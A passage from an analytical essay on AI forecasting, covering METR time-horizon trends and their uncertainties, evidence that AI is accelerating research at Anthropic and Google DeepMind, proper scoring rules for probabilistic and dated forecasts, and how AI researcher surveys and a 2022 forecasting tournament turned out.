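Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the time horizon within a few years. The table starts each trend from a horizon of one hour. The four-month figure comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which suggested that progress might have sped up to that rate in 2024. The 196-day figure comes from an update by METR (2026) that used more tasks.

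| Models covered by the trend | Doubling time | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 11 hours |
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 13 hours |
| 2024 only | 4 months | 64 hours |
| Recent models, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 102 hours |

After two years, the slowest trend reaches a long working day and the fastest reaches two and a half working weeks. Anyone extending the trend has to decide whether to include the earlier years, when progress was slower.

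### How reliable is the time horizon?

The newest models are always the hardest to measure, because METR needs some tasks that they fail. In February 2026 it gave Claude Opus 4.6 an interval of 5 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, the two ends are about 15 months of progress apart. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The newsletter Understanding AI attributes the interval's width to the model's success with some of the hardest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a researcher at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

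In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It later added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. The "working week" figure is therefore better supported than it would have been in the spring. Long tasks are expensive to time, though, because experts must be paid to spend days on them. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

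Errors in the human times probably affect the horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but each would still be the same multiple of the one before. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

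Doubling the length of a task may also not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in horizons before 2025 may therefore overstate how much AI improved, but this can't explain the growth since o3, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

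METR defends using an exponential trend because it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. But that comparison only went up to March 2025, so it is weak evidence about whether growth has since become faster than exponential. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, although the early part of such a curve looks exponential too.

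The more serious objection is that METR picked tasks that a computer can score. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for success, and this works best where a computer can check the answer. Progress on such tasks could easily be faster than progress on work in general. METR concedes that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. An eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work for a new employee or freelancer than for someone who knows the project well.

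METR replies that the trend seems to be similar in other fields, though the horizons differ. Its 2025 study included driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found exponential growth there too, but much of that data was less robust than the original data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week in software could have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

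In November METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is behind people on these tasks, but they don't show how fast it is catching up. Measuring that would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

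The companies' own figures suggest that AI's performance on real work lags well behind its benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with what OpenAI and Google reported about tasks inside their companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons were growing at the latest rate, real work would be about 18 months behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. That is only four months of data. Naam also converted the benchmark figures from Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the method. I still expect a large gap to remain, because METR's own results point the same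 way.

Revenue is the main evidence that AI's usefulness is also rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. A year later, those two companies and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were earning $30.4 billion. Customers presumably pay for usefulness rather than benchmark scores, but revenue also grows when more people try a product that has hardly changed.

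### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, progress could accelerate without companies hiring more people or buying more chips. The most detailed investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

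METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

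METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a plausible reason, but readers have to take METR's word for the 80% in particular. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. There is therefore fairly good public evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but much weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

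Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

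According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. It also said that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

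Those two accounts of Google are hard to reconcile, unless a lot changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. I give more weight to the October report because it is based on a measured index. But the results from Anthropic and Google could both be right. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, guessed that Google DeepMind got much less help from AI because its models were substantially worse at coding and machine-learning research.

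The same essay explains why a large speed-up in programming might hardly show in the overall pace. It estimates that engineers were working 1.6 times as fast but that AI progress as a whole was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and some progress comes just from training on more chips and data.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reverses this argument, starting from METR's figure. Suppose better methods account for 60% of normal progress and more training compute for the other 40%. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution from methods must rise from 60% to 160% of the original total, so methods must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Suppose also that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and computing power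 for experiments. Under a standard economic formula, output then grows with the square root of the work, so researchers must do about seven times as much work (2.7²). Cotra raises this estimate to roughly ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

The sevenfold increase depends heavily on the formula. If researchers' work mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the increase would be about fourfold.

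Cotra's figure of ten times is also far above what studies of programmers have found. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study from February that measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own coding speed-up at about four times. Lifland and colleagues suspect that employees overestimate it, and Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was two times. Some of the gap between these numbers and Cotra's comes from newer models and from differences between coding and research as a whole. But if the true figure is much nearer two than ten, either Cotra's formula is wrong or AI explains less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

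## How to score a forecast made years ahead

A forecast that gives a probability is rarely just right or wrong. Shane Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If it arrives in 2031, his forecast will have been worse than one that gave a 10% chance and better than one that gave 90%. Measuring the difference requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number.

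### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event,

Brier score = (q − y)²,

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and more negative scores are worse. I. J. Good proposed this rule in 1952, years before he forecast the ultraintelligent machine. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score, while Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for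 estimation and forecast evaluation*).

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose someone believes p and states q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the second is zero only if q = p. The expected log score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the score is highest at q = p.

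Some formulas that look fair are improper. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of scoring by the absolute difference between q and y. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect an error of 0.42 if they forecast 30%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 0%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the same person would expect 0.21 for forecasting 30% and 0.30 for forecasting 0%.

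The choice between the Brier and log scores matters most for very confident forecasts. If a sceptic gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.980, hardly different from the 0.998 for a forecast of 0.1%. The log scores differ more, at −4.61 and −6.91, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares that 0% forecast to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible would therefore be wise to give it a small probability anyway.

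When there are more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them, which can give odd results. In one of MacKay's examples, one forecaster gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning a match, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If Brazil wins, the second forecaster has the better log score because they gave a win more probability. But the first has the better Brier score, only because they spread the remaining probability more evenly between a draw and a loss.

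### Scoring dates, quantities and ranges

A forecast of *when* something will happen is really a long series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx.

Here F(x) is the probability that the event will have happened by date x, and y is the date when it happens. The term 1[y ≤ x] is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from then on. If dates are in years, the score is in years too, and lower is better. The same formula works for a quantity such as a benchmark score.

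The CRPS can also score a forecast that names only one year. It treats the forecast as putting all its probability on that year, so the score is the number of years between that year and the event. Suppose one forecaster says "2029" and another spreads the probability evenly from 2025 to 2045. If the event comes in 2029, the first scores 0 and the second scores 3.5 years. If it comes in 2035, the first scores 6 years and the second 1.7.

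This may be harsh on someone who meant "around 2029". The judge could instead guess how confident the forecaster was, but then the guess determines much of the score. If a deadline passes without the event, a forecaster who was 90% sure gets a log score of −2.30 and one who was 60% sure gets −0.92. Reporting the error in years is safer, as is trying several levels of confidence to see whether the ranking of the forecasters changes. Some forecasters say the event may never happen. "Never" has no date, so to use the CRPS the judge has to choose a final date, such as 2100, and stop counting there.

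Other forecasters give a range. Nicholas Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. If the readers judged their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten intervals would contain the answer. For one question, readers estimated what share of the other contestants the best AI would have beaten in a major programming contest. Their intervals were so narrow and so different from one another that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever it is. Carlini could therefore show, two years before the question came due, that the readers were overconfident, and he saw the same pattern throughout the survey. Some readers set an upper limit below 50%, which OpenAI's o1 model had probably already passed.

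Readers who were unsure could have answered "0 to 100%", but they had nothing at stake, and an answer that wide feels like no answer. A proper scoring rule for 90% intervals adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the result is 99, an interval of 80 to 90 scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, while an interval of 0 to 100 scores 100.

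### Three forecasters and one event

Suppose A, B and C forecast the same event, whose definition they agree on. The table gives their probabilities and log scores for three possible outcomes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event by the end of 2026 | 20% | 60% | 2% |
| Probability of the event in 2027 | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of later or never | 65% | 30% | 97% |
| Log score if it has not happened by the end of 2026 | −0.22 | −0.92 | −0.02 |
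| Total if it then happens in 2027 | −1.90 | −2.30 | −4.61 |
| Total if it has not happened by the end of 2027 | −0.43 | −1.20 | −0.03 |

If 2026 passes without the event, A scores ln 0.80, B scores ln 0.40 and C, the sceptic, scores ln 0.98. C is then ahead and B is last. If the event happens in 2027, C drops to last, far behind the other two.

Each total is the sum of the yearly scores. Once 2026 has passed, the judge has to divide A's 15% for 2027 by the remaining 80%, which gives 18.75%. The log of that is −1.674, and adding the −0.223 from 2026 gives −1.897, which equals ln 0.15, the score for A's original forecast of 2027. The log score is therefore the same whether the judge scores year by year or waits until the end.

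C's early lead is also much smaller than it looks. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. After the quiet year, that ratio is 0.98 to 0.80 in C's favour, so someone who had trusted A and C equally should now favour C by only about 55 to 45. If the event happens in 2027, the ratio over the two years is 15 to 1 in A's favour, and the same person should favour A by about 94 to 6.

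The scoring rule can also change the winner. If the judge uses the CRPS and counts only the two deadlines at the end of 2026 and 2027, B wins with 0.45, against 0.46 for A and 0.94 for C. B was badly wrong about 2026 but had given the event a 70% chance by the end of 2027, twice as much as A, and the CRPS, unlike the log score, gives credit for being close. A judge who picks the rule after seeing these numbers can choose whether A or B wins.

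### Scoring forecasts that are still open

C is ahead at the end of 2026, and it is fair to report that, but the result isn't final. Each year without the event slightly improves the scores of forecasters who expected it late or never, and the year it happens can erase all their gains. Interim scores for an open forecast should therefore come with the scores each forecaster would get if the event happened next year, as in the table.

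Counting expired deadlines is more misleading than an interim score. Until an event happens, every forecast of it whose deadline has passed has failed, so a judge who looks only at those forecasts will find nothing but failures, even on the day before the event. This record shows that some people were too early, and perhaps that their methods were bad, but it would be the same whether the event was one year away or a thousand.

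It is also hard to tell whether anyone's probabilities for AGI are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

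### How few old forecasts can be scored

The accuracy of long-range forecasts is not much better known in other fields. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He found a few studies of large collections of forecasts, all with serious flaws, and no study of varied long-range forecasts without those flaws.

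Some old forecasts are precise enough to check, but many are too vague. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which can be compared with the actual figure. A vaguer one from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count, or one that played excellent chess. Another forecast from 1964 was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet would make that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

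Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. When researchers looked for the true figure, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, which makes them hard to score. Getting half of your predictions right is a fine result if you were 50% sure of each, but a poor one if you were 90% sure. Forecasters had little reason to be careful, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

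Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study, hoping to do better, but the study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year. So a person who said "by 2000" could be marked wrong because the event happened in 1970.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research comes closest to what Muehlhauser wanted. Tetlock asked experts precise political and economic questions reaching up to 25 years ahead. But when he published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions had come due, so the "long-term" results mostly covered three to five years. His later project, which identified the superforecasters, mainly used questions that closed within six months. The superforecasters did about as well a year before a question closed as four months before, which is encouraging, but the forecasts about AI covered much longer periods.

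### Vague claims and claims with several parts

A judge can still score a vague claim if it is true on every reasonable reading or false on every one. If the result depends on the reading, the judge can report the result for each. For new forecasts, the people involved can name someone to decide. One Metaculus question was whether a type of cold-fusion device would produce "fairly convincing evidence" that it worked. Two named people would decide, and three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. The forecasters therefore had to predict what the judges would think as well as what the device would do.

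Each condition added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true. If three independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three is only 51%. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts a hit only if every condition holds. It calls a forecast partial if it was right in direction but missed a condition, for example because the right event happened on the wrong scale. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, which gives a score of 48% on hits alone or 57% if partials get half credit. Half credit makes a bigger difference for the ten predictions made in 2025, where two hits and five partials score 20% without it and 45% with it.

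The rule is sensible, but the forecasters applied it to their own predictions. The scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* contains some generous grades. One 2021 prediction was that small models would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The scorecard counts this as a hit, based on a model that scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. Two predictions from 2023 had not come true a year later, but only one was graded a miss. The other was graded a partial because "there's still time".

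Grading each part separately would avoid some of this. One of the 2025 predictions was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States *and* sway some of the 2026 elections. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the opposition became a campaign issue, but that the grade was due before the November vote. One half of the prediction had succeeded and the other was still open, but a grade of "partial" suggests that half of it failed.

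On 1 January 2018, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight that run to 2050, and he reviews them every year. Each one says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or both, or that it will not happen in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) marks predictions green if they were accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He never edits the original wording. He also refuses to excuse anyone's missed deadline because of Covid, arguing that people who predict technology too early have always underestimated unexpected delays.

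The colours show which way a forecaster tends to err, which a hit rate does not. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2021" turns green as soon as 2021 begins, even if the event never happens. Brooks said no motorway lane would be reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He marked this correct, while admitting that he had expected such lanes and that nobody seemed to be working on them. The dates also come without probabilities, so a very safe prediction gets the same colour as a daring one.

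The definitions used to score a forecast can also change. In 2025 Brooks added a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what people had promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which have no driver but have remote staff who can direct them. That is a fair reading of what "driverless" meant in 2018, but it protects his own forecast. He has also changed a definition to his own disadvantage. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count Waymo-style services as driverless taxis when scoring his prediction that such taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. He then declared that prediction and six others settled ahead of their dates, marked them with asterisks, and left 19 open.

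### Milestones and the pace of progress

A judge can start checking a forecast for 2045 now if the forecaster also predicted milestones along the way. The forecaster must have named them in advance, because it is easy to look back and find a milestone that fits. Even then, a milestone may turn out to be only weakly linked to the final event. For example, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess.

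Forecasts for the same year can also err in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters expected too little progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and too much on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had been 72%, the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 81%.

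A pace multiplier divides actual progress by forecast progress, which puts such results on a common scale. For SWE-bench Verified it is (81 − 72) / (88 − 72) = 0.56, so AI improved on it at a little over half the expected pace. On the log-odds scale, which corrects for percentages bunching up near 100%, the multiplier is 0.48. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses this kind of multiplier and puts progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

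The multiplier, actual pace divided by forecast pace, shows whether progress is slower than forecast or has stalled. At a steady 65% of the forecast pace, something due after 24 months would take about 37. That estimate could be too short if the forecast has AI speeding up its own development, because a slow start also delays the speed-up. It would be too long if a real speed-up has begun since the measurement. An ordinary average of multipliers can also mislead. If AI moves at half the forecast pace on one measure and twice the pace on another, the ordinary average is 1.25, which looks like fast progress, while the geometric mean is 1, which correctly treats the two as cancelling out.

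### Baselines and questions that overlap

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser gives the example of someone who always assigns a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and is perfectly calibrated. The remedy is to compare forecasters' scores with the score of a simple method anyone could have used at the time, such as extending the existing trend.

Suppose it rains on 10% of days. Someone who says "10%" every day will be well calibrated and have an average Brier score of 0.09. A better forecaster might separate the half of days when the chance is 2% from the half when it is 18%, and would be just as well calibrated but score 0.084. Only the improvement of 0.006 reflects knowledge of the weather. A score of 0.084 would be much more impressive in a place where it rains on half of days, because saying "50%" every day would score 0.25 there. MacKay concludes that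 scores from tournaments with different questions can't be compared fairly.

In the example of A, B and C, a simple baseline might give the event a 5% chance in each year that it hasn't yet happened. If the event happens in 2027, the baseline's log score is ln(0.95 × 0.05) = −3.05. A and B both score better than that, and C scores worse. The State of AI Report makes a similar point about its own hit rate. A coin flip is the wrong comparison for its predictions, because most were about unusual events, and someone who predicted nothing unusual every year would usually have been right.

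Overlapping questions can make one success or failure look like many. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of passing each of ten similar tests by 2027, and AI will either pass them all or fail them all. If AI passes, the forecaster's log scores add up to −16.1, but the forecaster made only one mistake, which deserves −1.61. The judge should average the scores on such questions and count them as one. The same applies to forecasters who share a method. If the hardware-based forecasts of Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil come true, they will be closer to one success than to four.

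### Hindsight and lucky winners

People usually ask who predicted an event after it has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why this gives the wrong answer. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But when they kept only roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the good forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. To judge those economists, we would also need to know how many other crises they had predicted.

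If forecasters are judged only after an AI breakthrough, the people who said every year that one was close will look best, whether or not they knew anything. Lerch and colleagues' analysis suggests grouping predictions by what was forecast instead of by what happened. The judge should collect all the occasions when someone said "within five years", about anything, and see how often they were right.

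Luck matters more when there are many forecasters. If 1,000 people each pick a year at random from the next 50, about 20 will name the right one. Proper scoring helps less than one might expect. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 people, whose typical errors in their probabilities ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. Someone with an error of 10 points beat someone with an error of 20 points 92% of the time in a direct match. Yet the contest's winner was most often around the 100th most accurate person, and the very best forecasters never won.

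This happens because the best forecasters give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate people's forecasts vary more, and with so many people, a few will happen to err in the direction of what occurs. If the true chance is 50% on each of 100 questions, a perfect forecaster always scores 25 in total. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

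The effect was weaker when Aldous assumed that even the best people made large errors, as they surely do when forecasting AI. He also assumed that people's errors are independent, but real forecasters read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. Fame may add to the problem because it works like a winner-takes-all prize. MacKay points out that such prizes encourage people who are behind to state more extreme probabilities than they believe.

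The best way to tell whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky is to have them forecast again. Tetlock's project did this with its superforecasters, who stayed highly accurate for two more years over hundreds of questions. But someone who forecasts thirty years ahead will seldom get a second try.

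## Scoring recent forecasts that can already be checked

People who forecast AI only a few years ahead can check their results and try again. Since 2016, several organisations have put precise questions about AI to thousands of researchers, to superforecasters and to the public, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the questions were about a single test or product, so the results are better evidence of who understood how fast AI was improving than of who was right about where it is heading.

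### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, the group that defined HLMI, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest round, which 2,778 people answered in autumn 2023. Each person answered a random selection of the questions. For each event, half of them were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, while the other half were given three numbers of years (usually 10, 20 and 50) and filled in the probabilities.

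The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reached 50%. The 2016 date for occupations comes from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk.

| Round | Researchers | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Nobody can score these dates until HLMI arrives, but the way they moved suggests that researchers weren't very sure of them. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 milestones moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had based their HLMI dates on their dates for particular tasks, both would probably have moved by similar amounts.

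The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations was at least 69 years in every round. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to several differences between the questions. Researchers who answered about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured more physical work, or guessed when employers would replace people, although the question told them not to. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this could explain a 69-year gap only if a great many researchers expected a disaster.

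Researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last that AI would take over (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). AI hasn't fully taken over any of those occupations, so they could still be right. But AI has since made some of its fastest progress in mathematics and programming, the respondents' own fields.

The format of the question also made a large difference. Researchers asked to fill in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, while those asked to fill in probabilities reached 50% only in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

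Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out two more steps between the answers and the published date. The analyst has to fit a probability curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. It also eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. They then averaged the probabilities. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50% and the combined date is 2047, even though two of the three expect it later. Using the middle researcher's date instead would give a later answer. Adamczewski's code is public, as AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced, so anyone can try other choices.

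Because the forecasts depend so much on format and method, a change of a few years between rounds means little. The 13-year drop is probably real, though, because even the format that produced later dates gave a 2023 forecast of 34 years until HLMI, down from 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

### How the researchers' milestones turned out

The milestones are easier to score than HLMI. Alexander went through the 32 from 2016 and found that six had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six had come later or were overdue. By the dates he lists, the number of late ones could be anywhere from five to eight, depending on how one treats misses of a year or less, but the errors don't lean strongly in either direction. The researchers named the right year for AI to write a high-school history essay (2023) and to play poker well enough to win the World Series (2019). Only one result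 fell outside their 90% range. They had been very confident that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't.

Alexander would have been impressed by the earlier forecasts, but AI Impacts asked the same questions again in 2022, mostly to different people. This time nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later or on time. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had already happened when the survey was done. A program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 was that this would take until 2027.

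Respondents may have assumed that the survey covered only things AI couldn't yet do. But ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable rather than a date. Someone who always answers "six years" would seem accurate about a 2022 event if surveyed in 2016, but would be six years off if surveyed in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if respondents kept to a date, and the six years expected if they kept to a number of years.

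The even score for 2016 is also partly due to Alexander counting in 2023, when a milestone that the researchers expected in the 2060s could only have been reached early or not reached yet. One such milestone was proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, which they expected in 2066. AI has now done this, forty years early, so a count made today would lean further towards underestimation.

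The later rounds did no better on mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-level problem in 27 years, or about 2050. The 2024 round surveyed over 1,000 researchers, and their median was about 2054, according to Todd. The expected date had apparently moved further away during a year of rapid progress in AI, which looks very much as if people were picking a date around 30 years away. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years after the 2024 survey.

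### The 2022 tournament

Most AI researchers have no training in forecasting, so people with a record of accuracy might have done better. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those that had been settled by mid-2025.

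Four of the forecasts were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

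| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

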